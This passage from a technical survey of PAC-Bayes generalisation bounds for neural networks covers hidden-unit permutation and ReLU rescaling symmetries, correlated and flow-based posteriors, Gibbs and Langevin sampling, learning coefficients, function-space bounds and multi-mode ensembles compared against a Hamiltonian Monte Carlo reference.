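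It also has a hard ceiling. The sum inside the logarithm includes $q(w)$, so it can never be smaller than $q(w)$, and hence

$$H_K-H(Q)\le\log K .$$

Gelberg and colleagues used at most $K=20$ in their MNIST experiments, which limits the saving to 3.0 nats. The full saving could be as much as 15.1 nats for ten hidden units, 74.7 for thirty and 3,242 for 600. For the 600-unit network, saving 3.0 nats would lower the certificate by less than 0.01 percentage points, and computing the full saving would take $600!$ terms for every draw.

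The safe direction holds for the expected value $H_K$, so a certificate also needs a margin for estimating it from finitely many draws. Gelberg and colleagues found that the estimator's variance grows with the size of the network. Much of this noise can be avoided by subtracting $-\log q(w)$ at the same draws instead of the exact $H(Q)$. For a Gaussian over $D$ weights, $\log q(w)$ varies by about $\sqrt{D/2}$ nats from draw to draw, or 109 nats for their 30-unit network, and the subtraction cancels these fluctuations. The saving measured on a single draw is then at most $\log K$, and the chance that it falls below $-t$ is at most $e^{-t}$. With $K=20$ and 10,000 draws, a margin of 0.2 nats is enough for 99% confidence.

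Random permutations also have little influence on training. If none of the sampled copies overlaps with $Q$, the correction is $\log K$ for any means and variances, so its gradient is zero. The copies most likely to overlap are those that swap two similar units, but with 30 units only 435 of the $2.7\times10^{32}$ orderings are single swaps. Gelberg and colleagues suggest sampling nearby copies more often but leave this to future work.

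### What a proof of separation would supply

To credit more than $\log K$, a certificate needs an argument that covers all the orderings without listing them. The distance theorem of Gelberg and colleagues limits how far away the nearest copy can be. Here we need the opposite, a guarantee that the copies are far enough apart. A standard inequality from information theory converts such a guarantee into a saving:

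$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^S)\ge\log h!-\log\sum_\pi B_\pi,\qquad B_\pi=\int\!\sqrt{q(w)\,q(\pi w)}\,dw .$$

$B_\pi$ is the overlap between $Q$ and one of its copies. It is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are well separated. The sum again has $h!$ terms, but for a mean-field Gaussian on a network with one hidden layer it simplifies. The weights of different units are independent, so $B_\pi$ is a product of overlaps $b_{ij}$ between the distributions of single units. The sum over all orderings is then at most the product of the row sums of the matrix $b$, which gives

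$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^S)\ge\log h!-\sum_{i=1}^h\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne i}b_{ij}\Big).$$

For 600 units, this requires computing 179,700 pairwise overlaps, each with a closed formula. If every weight has standard deviation $s$ under $Q$, two units whose centres are a distance $d_{ij}$ apart have overlap $b_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}^2/8s^2}$. If every pair is also at least $9.4\,s$ apart, overlap reduces the saving by at most 6 nats, and the certified saving is at least 3,236 nats. In a deeper network, the same calculation works for one hidden layer at a time, or for several hidden layers if no two are adjacent.

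So for one hidden layer, exploiting exponentially many symmetries is less hopeless than Dziugaite and Roy thought, but two obstacles remain. First, units that $Q$ leaves at the prior overlap completely, so reordering them saves nothing. If 300 of the 600 units are idle, the inequality guarantees a saving of at most 1,531 nats, compared with a true maximum of 1,827. Second, the prior must be symmetric, and centring it at zero may add more to the KL than the orderings can save.

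### Removing the rescalings of ReLU units

Rescaling is a continuous symmetry, so there is no finite list of copies to average over. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) remove the copies from the weights instead. They illustrate the problem with a single hidden unit, $f(x)=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$. If the prior is a standard Gaussian and both weights have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 under $Q$, the KL is 1 nat. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the function unchanged for every draw of the weights but raises the KL to 99 nats.

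One solution replaces each weight vector with a description $\psi(w)$ that is the same for all its rescaled copies and still determines the function. The description consists of the sign of every weight and the product of the weights along every path through the network. Rescaling a hidden unit multiplies its incoming weights by $c$ and its outgoing weights by $1/c$. Each path through the unit contains one incoming and one outgoing weight, so these factors cancel in the product.

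The PAC-Bayes proof still holds after this replacement. Its change-of-measure step needs only a function to average, and the difference between true and training loss depends on $w$ only through $\psi(w)$. The complexity term becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\psi Q\|\psi P)$, the divergence between the distributions of $\psi(w)$ under $Q$ and $P$. This term can't be larger than $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, because applying the same map to two distributions never increases the KL divergence between them. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, lacks this guarantee. Rouchouse and colleagues give an example with one hidden unit in which it rises from 6 to 11.

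The new term is hard to compute. A product of Gaussian weights is not Gaussian, and different paths share weights, so their products are not independent. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore consider two looser alternatives that stay in weight space. One rescales each unit by a random factor that may depend on the weights, and the other uses one fixed factor per unit. The divergences are ordered as follows:

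$$\mathrm{KL}(\psi Q\|\psi P)\;\le\;\text{best random factors}\;\le\;\text{best fixed factors}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

Only the version with fixed factors is practical. Take a unit with $p$ incoming weights, including its bias, and $r$ outgoing weights. Let $a$ and $b$ be the sums of their expected squares under $Q$, and let the prior be centred at zero with variance $\sigma^2$. Multiplying the incoming weights by $c$ and dividing the outgoing ones by $c$ makes the KL

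$$\frac{c^2a+b/c^2}{2\sigma^2}-(p-r)\log c+\text{constant}.$$

The fraction is smallest when the two groups are balanced. The logarithm appears because rescaling also widens $Q$ in $p$ directions and narrows it in $r$. The best $c$ for one unit can be found by solving a quadratic equation. The algorithm updates the units in turn. It converges to the unique optimum from any starting point because the objective is strictly convex in the logarithms of the factors.

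Rouchouse and colleagues tested this on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million weights and 86% test accuracy. The KL typically fell by a factor of four and the bound by a factor of two, and some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous. The bound fell less because the form they used grows roughly with the square root of the KL.

### How much of that gain comes from symmetry?

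Rescaling a diagonal Gaussian by fixed factors gives another diagonal Gaussian with the same training error. The method therefore cannot improve on the best diagonal Gaussian for a given prior, and any bound it improves is in effect an ordinary bound for a better diagonal Gaussian.

Their starting point left plenty of room for improvement. On MNIST the prior had a standard deviation of 1, while $Q$ had a standard deviation of 0.03 for every weight, a value they picked by trying several instead of training it on the bound. Consider a made-up unit with 785 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, in which the squared trained weights of each group add up to 0.5:

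| Prior variance | KL without rescaling | KL with the best fixed factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,391 nats | 272 nats |
| Tuned | 348 nats | 230 nats |

With the wide prior, the best rescaling factor is about 25. It widens the incoming weights to a standard deviation of 0.76, close to the prior's, and narrowing the outgoing weights adds little to the KL because there are so few of them. Tuning the prior variance achieves most of the same reduction in KL, and a union bound allows this tuning by adding a few nats. Once the prior variance is tuned, rescaling lowers the KL by a factor of only 1.5.

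The symmetry's actual contribution is the difference between the version with fixed factors and $\mathrm{KL}(\psi Q\|\psi P)$, which remains uncomputed. A 600-unit layer has 600 directions of rescaling. To illustrate the scale, suppose $Q$ had the same centre as the prior and were ten times narrower along each of these directions, independently across units. The difference would then be about 1,085 nats, a third of the maximum for the orderings.

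### A scale-invariant Laplace approximation

A related correction improves predictions but does not produce a bound. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its covariance to $(C+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $C$ is the curvature of the loss summed over the training data and $\lambda$ is one over the prior variance. Practitioners often choose $\lambda$ to maximise the approximate marginal likelihood computed from this Gaussian. Rescaling the units changes $C$ but not $\lambda I$, so weights that compute the same function can get different Gaussians.

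Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, measured the effect on 20 rescaled versions of one Fashion-MNIST network. The chosen $\lambda$ varied by a factor of 4.1, the log marginal likelihood by about 34,700 nats, and some predicted probabilities by as much as 0.26. They remove this variation, up to rounding error, by bringing the network to a standard scaling before fitting the Gaussian. A parameter $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between incoming and outgoing weights, with equal lengths at $\gamma=0.5$, and they also choose it by marginal likelihood.

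On a CIFAR-10 network without normalisation layers, accuracy stayed at about 77%, while the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.248 to 0.130. Applying the method to only the last layer of CIFAR-100 ResNets brought no improvement, because training had already left that layer close to the standard scaling.

The invariance guarantee covers the approximate marginal likelihood and the predictive uncertainty, but not the error on new data. In the original coordinates, the corrected prior depends on the trained weights, which PAC-Bayes does not allow. One could still get an ordinary weight-space certificate by using the rescaled Gaussian as $Q$ with a zero-centred prior whose variance comes from a list fixed in advance.

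Pal and Rai do not account for reorderings of the hidden units, but these affect model comparison much less than uncorrected rescaling does. On CIFAR-10, the corrected log marginal likelihood is 12,400 nats higher for a network of width 64 than for one of width 128. Counting every ordering as a separate, equal peak would shift the comparison towards the wider network by only 291 nats per hidden layer. Without the correction, the ranking reversed in all 400 comparisons when Pal and Rai rescaled the narrower network strongly and the wider one only slightly.

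### Combining the two savings

The savings from reordering and rescaling can be combined. With a zero-centred prior that has one variance for all weights, one can first rescale $Q$ to a better Gaussian $\tilde Q$ and then average $\tilde Q$ over the orderings:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q^S\|P)=\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\|P)-\mathrm{KL}(\tilde Q\|\tilde Q^S).$$

The second term must be evaluated after the rescaling, because rescaling units by different factors changes the distances between them. The decomposition by Honavar and colleagues also covers both symmetries together, along with other redundancies such as surplus units, but its exact form requires the distributions that $Q$ and $P$ induce over functions. Rouchouse and colleagues leave open whether the best random factors would reach $\mathrm{KL}(\psi Q\|\psi P)$, and how to approximate those factors.

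Even together, the two reductions might not give a tighter bound than the one from 2017. For the 600-unit network, the full reduction from the orderings is cancelled if a zero-centred prior adds 0.007 nats per weight to the KL divergence. Including the illustrative 1,085 nats from rescaling raises that limit to only 0.009 nats per weight.

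## Can a richer distribution replace the Gaussian inside the bound?

A richer distribution can replace the Gaussian, but so far this has done little to improve the certificates for large networks. Normalising flows and Gaussians with correlated weights both fit into a PAC-Bayes bound, but they mainly improve the shape of $Q$ within one mode. The Gibbs posterior has the ideal shape and covers every mode, but bounds for it depend either on a sampler whose convergence nobody has verified or on constants that nobody has calculated.

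The obstacle is that a certificate usually needs the density of $Q$ to bound $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ and independent draws from $Q$ to bound $\hat L(Q)$. A Gaussian provides both, whereas a Markov chain provides correlated draws and no density.

### Gaussians with correlated weights

Allowing correlations is the smallest step away from a diagonal Gaussian, and Pitas improved MNIST bounds by 4 to 8% with correlations among the weights into each hidden unit. A full covariance is out of reach, because for a layer with 784 inputs and 600 units it has about 110 billion separate entries. Huang, Touati and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow*, describe a structured version that needs fewer than a million numbers for the same layer. They draw the layer's weight matrix as

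$$W=M+A\,(S\odot E)\,B,$$

where $M$ is the mean, $E$ is independent standard Gaussian noise and $S$ holds one scale per weight. The matrix $A$ mixes the rows and $B$ mixes the columns. Both are triangular with ones on the diagonal, so they leave volume unchanged, and the determinant of the covariance is the product of the squared scales. The KL divergence to a Gaussian prior therefore still has a closed formula.

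Without the separate scales or any mixing, each weight's variance would have to be a row factor times a column factor, which is more restrictive than an ordinary diagonal Gaussian. When Huang and colleagues fitted random Gaussian targets, this restricted version did worse than the diagonal one, and the version with separate scales did better.

In *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, Schnaus, Lee and colleagues (2023) put the structure into the prior as well. They train a network on one dataset and fit a Laplace approximation whose curvature matrix for each layer is a Kronecker product, a large matrix built from two small ones. This Gaussian becomes the prior for a second dataset. The posterior's curvature is then a sum of Kronecker products, which is awkward to invert, so they replace it with the closest single product. The bound still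 holds because this only changes which Gaussian serves as $Q$.

Using LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, they learned a prior on MNIST digits and computed bounds for NotMNIST, a set of letters in ten classes. Because they learned the prior without using any letters, they did not need to split the data. Each refinement tightened the bound, but only the full combination made it non-vacuous, at 88.5%, compared with an error of 90% for random guessing among ten equally common classes.

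A covariance that treats each layer separately also misses the correlations between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. In the wide linear network that Coker and colleagues analysed, including those correlations reduced the KL divergence needed to learn a slope from 100 nats to half a nat.

### Normalising flows

A normalising flow starts with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and passes it through an invertible function $g$ with adjustable parameters, so that $w=g(\epsilon)$. The result can be curved or skewed, and its density is still available:

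$$\log q(w)=\log q_0(\epsilon)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial\epsilon}\right|,$$

where $q_0$ is the density of the noise. The determinant measures how much $g$ stretches volume near $\epsilon$. Huang and colleagues keep it manageable by applying one invertible function to each column of a weight matrix and another to each row. They write that they were the first to use flows to tighten a PAC-Bayes bound, and they report a smaller generalisation gap than with independent noise.

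Independent draws from a flow are easy to obtain, so the training error is no harder to bound than with a Gaussian. The KL divergence is harder to bound because it no longer has a closed form. One has to estimate it by averaging $\log(q/p)$ over draws from the flow, and an underestimate would make the certificate invalid. Huang and colleagues therefore derive a bound on the estimation error that holds with high probability.

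For a narrow Gaussian over 471,000 weights, the log-ratio varies by about 485 nats from draw to draw, so an average of 10,000 draws is typically off by only about 5 nats. But the log-ratio has no upper limit, so the inequality that bounds $\hat L(Q)$ does not apply to it. Rare draws with very large log-ratios could raise the true KL without appearing in the sample, and a guarantee has to rule this out.

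A flow can cover several modes, because an invertible continuous function can push most of the Gaussian's probability into separate regions joined by thin bridges. However, a flow that draws each layer independently cannot represent two orderings of the hidden units, because the two layers must use the same ordering and would not match in half of the draws. Even a flow without this limitation would gain at most $\log K$ nats from covering $K$ equal modes, so it would improve a bound mainly by having a better shape than the Gaussian.

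*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (Erdogan, 2025) builds the symmetries into the flow. Erdogan first permutes the hidden units of many trained networks to match a reference network and, in two of three designs, also normalises the scale of each ReLU unit. Erdogan then trains a flow to turn Gaussian noise into such weights. On small, easy tasks, the sampled networks were about as good as trained ones. On harder tasks, single samples were worse, although averaging the predictions of several samples gave comparable results. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the error of single draws, so the improvement from averaging doesn't help it. A certificate would also need the prior's density after the same alignment and scaling.

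### Averaging over the last layer exactly

Another approach keeps a Gaussian over the weights and works with the richer distribution of the network's outputs. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* uses the fact that an output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations $h_j$. If the last-layer weights are independent Gaussians with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $s_j$, then for fixed hidden weights the output is Gaussian too. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, the probability of an error is

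$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{y\sum_j\mu_jh_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2h_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. An output that averages two standard deviations on the correct side of zero is wrong 2.3% of the time.

This probability changes smoothly with $\mu_j$ and $s_j$, unlike the error of a single draw, so one can train on the 0–1 error directly instead of the cross-entropy. Over all draws of the hidden weights, the output follows a mixture of many Gaussians, which can have several peaks. In a very wide network, the randomness of the hidden layers largely averages out, so the output is close to a single Gaussian. The KL is that of an ordinary Gaussian $Q$ in either case. The method improves training but does not reduce the distance between the best Gaussian and the Gibbs posterior.

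### The Gibbs posterior around a private prior

Entropy-SGD is a training method that Chaudhari and colleagues published in 2017 to find wide valleys in the loss. It looks for weights $w$ with a high local entropy,

$$F(w)=\log\int e^{-\tau\hat L(w')-\frac{\tau\gamma}{2}\|w'-w\|^2}\,dw',$$

which is high when many weight vectors near $w$ have a low loss. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, show that $F(w)$ equals $\log Z$, up to a constant, for a Gaussian prior centred at $w$ with variance $1/(\tau\gamma)$. Here $\tau$ plays the role of $n\lambda$, and $Q$ is the exact Gibbs posterior for that prior. Entropy-SGD therefore reduces $-\log Z$, the part of the bound that no choice of $Q$ can change, by moving the centre of the prior.

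The prior then depends on the training data, which invalidates the bound. Indeed, available versions of Entropy-SGD quickly reached zero training error on random labels, which no classifier can predict on new data. Dziugaite and Roy repair this with differential privacy:

1. Instead of maximising $F$, they sample $w$ with density proportional to $e^{\beta F(w)}$.
2. Their loss has a range of 4, so replacing one training image changes $\hat L$ by at most $4/n$ and $F$ by at most $4\tau/n$. The probability of any outcome then changes by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon=8\beta\tau/n$.
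3. For such a prior, the PAC-Bayes bound still holds if one adds $2n\varepsilon^2$ nats to the complexity term.

With $\beta=1$ and $\tau=\sqrt n$, the addition is 128 nats for any sample size. On two-class MNIST, a convolutional network had a test error of about 2% and a bound of roughly 3%, compared with the 2017 bound of 16.1%.

Little of this improvement can come from the non-Gaussian shape of $Q$. With a training error of 2%, the privacy penalty alone raises the certificate to about 3.1%, so the KL divergence between the Gibbs posterior and its Gaussian prior can add very little. As with priors trained on a separate part of the data, most of the learning is in the prior's centre. The noise that privacy requires also limits how well the network learns. On the ten-class version, the test errors were 3 to 8%, roughly five to ten times worse than the state of the art.

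The bound also assumes that a sampler has converged. Dziugaite and Roy use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to each step of gradient descent so that the weights eventually follow the target distribution. They prove that a large enough number of steps suffices, but that number is unknown and may depend on the data. They ran the sampler far beyond the point where it seemed to have converged and found almost no violations of the bounds on held-out data, but they still call the bounds "optimistic".

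Multiple modes make it harder to judge whether a chain has converged. A chain that keeps the hidden units in the order of its random starting weights does no harm, since that order doesn't depend on the data. But if the chain hasn't had time to move between functionally distinct solutions, one training image could affect which solution it ends up in by more than $\varepsilon$ allows.

### Langevin sampling without convergence

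If the prior is independent of the data, a bound can do without convergence. Start the sampler at a random draw from $P$, and let $Q_t$ be the distribution of the weights after time $t$. By the identity behind the λ bound, $n\lambda\hat L(Q_t)+\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P)$ exceeds its minimum by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|Q^*)$. A Markov process that leaves $Q^*$ unchanged can never increase this divergence. The sum therefore never exceeds its starting value, $n\lambda\hat L(P)$, and

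$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P)\le n\lambda\big[\hat L(P)-\hat L(Q_t)\big].$$

This bound requires neither the density of $Q_t$ nor the value of $Z$. Apart from the losses, it depends only on the temperature $1/(n\lambda)$, as the title of *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025) suggests. Chains restarted from fresh prior draws are independent, so the usual inequality also bounds the training error. The argument requires a sampler that leaves $Q^*$ exactly unchanged. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with its accept-or-reject step does this, but SGLD with finite steps and random batches does so only approximately.

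This makes the bound looser. Suppose that $\lambda=1$, the average loss is 0.25 under the prior and 0.02 after sampling, and the training error is 6.5%. The KL is then at most 0.23 nats per example, which gives a certificate of 35%. Ujváry and colleagues had the same training error on full MNIST and obtained a certificate of 17.6% by estimating the KL, but they had to assume convergence.

Since the loss is at most 1, the bound on the KL is at most $n\lambda$. The resulting bound on the gap between training and true error is of order $\sqrt\lambda$ in general and $\lambda$ when the training error is small. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) gives the same orders for earlier bounds that hold along the whole training path, and notes that those bounds apply equally to random labels. They must therefore become vacuous once the temperature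 is low enough for a network to memorise random labels. Dziugaite (2018), in *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning*, makes a similar objection to stability analyses that ignore the labels.

In practice, the useful range of temperatures is narrow. When Dziugaite and Roy ran SGLD on two-class MNIST, an exponent $\tau$ of 200 left the error close to 50%, even with the true labels. At 800, the generalisation gap was almost zero for both true and random labels, but the error on the true labels was still relatively large. At 20,000, the network overfitted random labels.

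To remain useful at low temperatures, a bound must distinguish real labels from random ones. Thermodynamic integration can do this, because $-\log Z$ is the area under the curve of training loss against the exponent. The area is small if the loss falls while the exponent is still small, and larger for random labels, which keep the loss high for longer. *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* presents a bound that stays informative at low temperatures, and compares training errors on true and random labels for a network with 400,000 weights trained on 2,000 MNIST images. Other recent work unifies the proofs. For example, *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* (2025) recovers the known orders for a version of SGLD whose steps occur at random times.

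### The learning coefficient

Wang and Yang avoid sampling and analyse the Gibbs posterior mathematically. Let $r(w)$ be the excess loss, the true loss of $w$ minus the lowest true loss any weights can reach. The Gibbs posterior has an exponent of $\omega n$, so $\omega$ plays the role of $\lambda$, and a constant $V$ describes how strongly the loss fluctuates between examples. For small enough $\omega$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

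$$\mathbb E_{w\sim Q^*}[r(w)]\le\frac{2}{\omega n\left(1-\frac{\omega V}{2}\right)}\left[-\log\mathbb E_{w\sim P}\big[e^{-cn\,r(w)}\big]+\log\frac2\delta\right],$$

where $c=\frac\omega2\left(1+\frac{\omega V}{2}\right)$. The proof uses the change of measure twice. One application limits the true loss by the training loss, and the other limits the training loss by the true loss. Together they remove the training data from the right-hand side, leaving an integral over the whole parameter space that depends only on the prior and the true loss.

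The value of this integral depends on how common nearly optimal weights are under the prior. Suppose that the prior probability of an excess loss below $t$ shrinks like $t^{\Lambda}(\log\frac1t)^{m-1}$ as $t$ goes to zero. Then

$$-\log\mathbb E_{w\sim P}\big[e^{-cn\,r(w)}\big]=\Lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+\text{constant}.$$

$\Lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which Wang and Yang call by its name in algebraic geometry, the real log canonical threshold. In a regular model with $d$ parameters it is $d/2$, and it can never be larger than that. Three models with two weights show how it can be smaller:

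| Excess loss | Shape of the minimum | $\Lambda$ | $m$ | Terms that grow with $n$, at $n=60{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | Single point | 1 | 1 | 11.0 nats |
| $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ | Curved valley | ½ | 1 | 5.5 nats |
| $(w_1w_2)^2$ | Two crossing valleys | ½ | 2 | 3.1 nats |

The learning coefficient therefore depends on the flat and crossing valleys that a Gaussian fits badly, but not on the number of separate modes. $K$ equal copies of a minimum multiply the probability of good weights by $K$, which lowers the constant by $\log K$ and leaves $\Lambda$ unchanged.

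For ReLU networks with squared loss, Wang and Yang assume that a smaller ReLU network plus noise generated the data, and that the weights and outputs are bounded. Using a result by Nagayasu and Watanabe, they prove that $\Lambda$ is at most half the number of weights in the smallest network that could have generated the data. If that smallest network has 10 inputs, five hidden units and one output, it has 61 weights, so $\Lambda$ is at most 30.5. This holds even if the trained network has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about a million weights.

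The size of the trained network can still matter through the constant, which Wang and Yang leave unspecified. A spare ReLU unit does not affect the network's output if its bias is negative enough to keep it off for every input. If the prior gives each spare unit a one-in-ten chance of having such a bias, switching off 1,000 of them adds about 2,300 nats. This amount does not grow with $n$, so it belongs in the constant, but at realistic sample sizes it could far exceed $\Lambda\log n$.

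Matrix factorisation, which is equivalent to a linear network with one hidden layer, has the same problem. Wang and Yang calculate $\Lambda$ exactly in this case. For a matrix with 1,000 rows, 20 columns and a true rank of two, and a network with ten hidden units, $\Lambda$ is 1,090 rather than 5,100, which is half the number of weights. But for $H$ hidden units and a $d_1\times d_2$ matrix, their upper bound on the constant grows like $H^2(d_1+d_2)$ times a logarithm, which is more than the number of weights, $H(d_1+d_2)$.

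The theorem does not give a numerical certificate, because its right-hand side contains the unknown true loss and an unspecified constant. Even the known part is loose. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and there is almost no noise, the best choice of $\omega$ makes the factor in front of the bracket about $128/n$. With 60,000 examples and a true network of 1,000 weights, $\Lambda$ could be as large as 500, and the leading term would then be 11.7, even though the squared difference between two such outputs is at most 4.

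The version for classification also requires that no label be nearly certain given the input, which is a poor description of clean digit images.

### Probabilities of functions instead of weights

Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, define both $P$ and $Q$ over functions. Choosing random weights from a prior induces a probability for each labelling function that the network can compute. Let $C$ be the set of functions that label every training example correctly, and let $Q$ be the prior restricted to $C$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is exactly $-\log P(C)$, and with zero training error the kl bound becomes

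$$L(Q)\le1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{-\log P(C)+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}\right).$$

With 10,000 examples and a complexity of 2,000 nats, this gives 18%.

The probability of a function is the total probability of all the weight vectors that compute it, so there are no symmetric copies to count. $Q$ also covers every functionally distinct solution that fits the data. However, $P(C)$, the chance that a network with random weights gets every training label right, is hard to calculate. At a probability of $e^{-2000}$, no feasible amount of sampling would find such a network.

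Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore replace the network with a Gaussian process, which assumes that the layers are infinitely wide and the random weights are independent. The outputs on any fixed set of inputs then have a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariance depends only on the architecture and the prior variances. But the probability that all $n$ outputs fall on the correct side is an $n$-dimensional integral with no simple formula, so it must also be approximated numerically.

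A rigorous certificate for a finite network would need a lower bound on $P(C)$, and neither approximation guarantees one. A finite network can be close to the Gaussian process for typical outputs while the log-probability of an event this rare still differs by many nats. The theorem also covers only networks drawn from the Bayesian posterior. Valle-Pérez and Louis apply it to networks trained by stochastic gradient descent because the two behave similarly in experiments.

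The bound works well as a predictor. *Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile many measures of generalisation are, notes that the bound rises with the share of corrupted labels, ranks MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order, and tracks the fall in test error as the dataset grows.

### Randomness from the data

In *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, Vashishtha (2026) obtains random network weights by training on randomly altered data. A Dirichlet process, which is a distribution over distributions, gives each training example a random weight and mixes in a few synthetic examples. A deterministic algorithm then trains the network on this data. In the MNIST experiments, synthetic examples should receive only about 0.02% of the total example weight.

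The resulting distribution over network weights can have any shape, but Vashishtha does not examine whether it has several modes. If every run starts from the same initial weights, the distribution probably does not cover the reordered copies. Different data weights could lead to functionally distinct solutions, although Vashishtha proves that the result of a fixed number of gradient steps depends continuously on the data distribution.

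The reported certificates, 8.8% to 16.1% for six networks with up to 4.2 million weights, are not valid. Vashishtha divides the space of examples into 256 cells and calculates the KL divergence from the number of training examples in each cell. Merging outcomes into cells can only lower a KL divergence, so this calculation gives a lower limit on the full divergence, while a valid bound requires an upper limit. If the synthetic examples come from a continuous distribution, the full divergence is infinite, because the posterior always puts positive weight on the exact training images and the prior never does.

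The error is obvious with a single cell, which the theorem permits because it allows any division into cells. The divergence is then zero, so the theorem would limit the true error of any network trained on 60,000 examples to 0.9 percentage points above its training error. This is false for a network that has memorised random labels. With 256 cells, each MNIST certificate is the training error plus 8.70 points.

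The table compares the methods that change $Q$ or the way its KL is measured.

| Method | Structure captured | Is the KL computable? | Largest network with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with Kronecker structure | Correlations within a layer | Yes, by formula | LeNet-5, at 88.5% (Schnaus and colleagues) |
| Normalising flow | Curved shapes, possibly several modes | By sampling, with a safety margin | Smaller gap than with independent noise (Huang and colleagues) |
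| Gibbs posterior, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Everything the chains reach | Estimated, assuming convergence | 118,282 weights, at 17.6% (Ujváry and colleagues) |
| Gibbs posterior around a private prior | Any shape near the prior's centre | Estimated, assuming convergence | About 2.4 million weights, if SGLD has converged (Dziugaite and Roy) |
| Sampler stopped at any time | Everything the chains reach | Upper limit from the fall in training loss | Useful only at high temperatures |
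| Learning coefficient | Flat and crossing valleys | Only its growth with $n$ | None (Wang and Yang) |
| Posterior over functions | All copies and all solutions that fit | Approximately, for infinite width | Estimates only (Valle-Pérez and Louis) |
| Dirichlet process over data | Not examined | No | None that is valid (Vashishtha) |

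## What do ensembles over several modes gain, and which bounds register it?

Averaging the predictions of networks from several modes improves accuracy. In *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024), Hauptvogel and Igel found that ensembles of 20 to 24 separately trained networks were 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points more accurate than the best single network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound does not register this gain because it bounds only the average error of individual networks. Bounds that count how often two networks fail on the same example do register it, but on real ensembles they can be much looser than an ordinary test on held-out data.

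### Ways to reach several modes

The simplest method is the deep ensemble, which trains the same architecture several times from different random starting weights and takes an equal average of the outputs. Separate runs usually end at functionally distinct solutions, as Fort and colleagues showed, so averaging can offset individual members' errors. But each member is a single point in weight space, so a deep ensemble represents the locations of some of the modes but not their widths.

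Wilson and Izmailov's MultiSWAG and mixtures of Laplace approximations capture the width of each mode by placing a Gaussian around each trained network. The Gaussians usually get equal probability in the mixture, whereas a mode's posterior probability depends on its volume as well as its height. Equal probabilities therefore give a narrow mode too much influence.

Parallel sampling chains with separate starting points don't require a Gaussian approximation. But if the chains never leave the regions where they start, the starting points determine how many samples come from each region. In Kobialka and colleagues' experiments, about 10 to 20 chains were enough.

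When a one-hidden-layer ReLU network the same size as the model generated the data, the posterior shrinks to equal spikes, and Rügamer points out that the limiting distribution of a deep ensemble has the same shape. But the spikes are symmetric copies, so averaging over them gains nothing. With extra hidden units, the posterior spreads along curves, which a set of points cannot match.

### Sixty million epochs of sampling

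Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to build a reference for judging how close these methods come to the posterior's predictions. They sampled the weights of a 20-layer ResNet on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps, each using the whole dataset. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The total computation equalled more than 60 million epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary training, whereas Hauptvogel and Igel trained a similar network for 200 epochs.

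The chains agreed much better on predictions than on weights. The $\hat R$ statistic, where 1 indicates agreement between chains, was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities. It was also low for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space. For the same computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one.

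Because a chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the posterior contains connected regions with many functionally distinct solutions. This supports the idea that one region can supply much of the useful variety, but the chains may have missed some of it, since $\hat R$ can compare only the regions they visited. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered regions could hold most of the probability.

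They then compared methods that need less computation with this reference. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method predicts the same label as the reference. Total-variation distance measures how far the method's predicted probabilities are from the reference's, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with the reference | Total-variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
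| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field Gaussian, 50 draws | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

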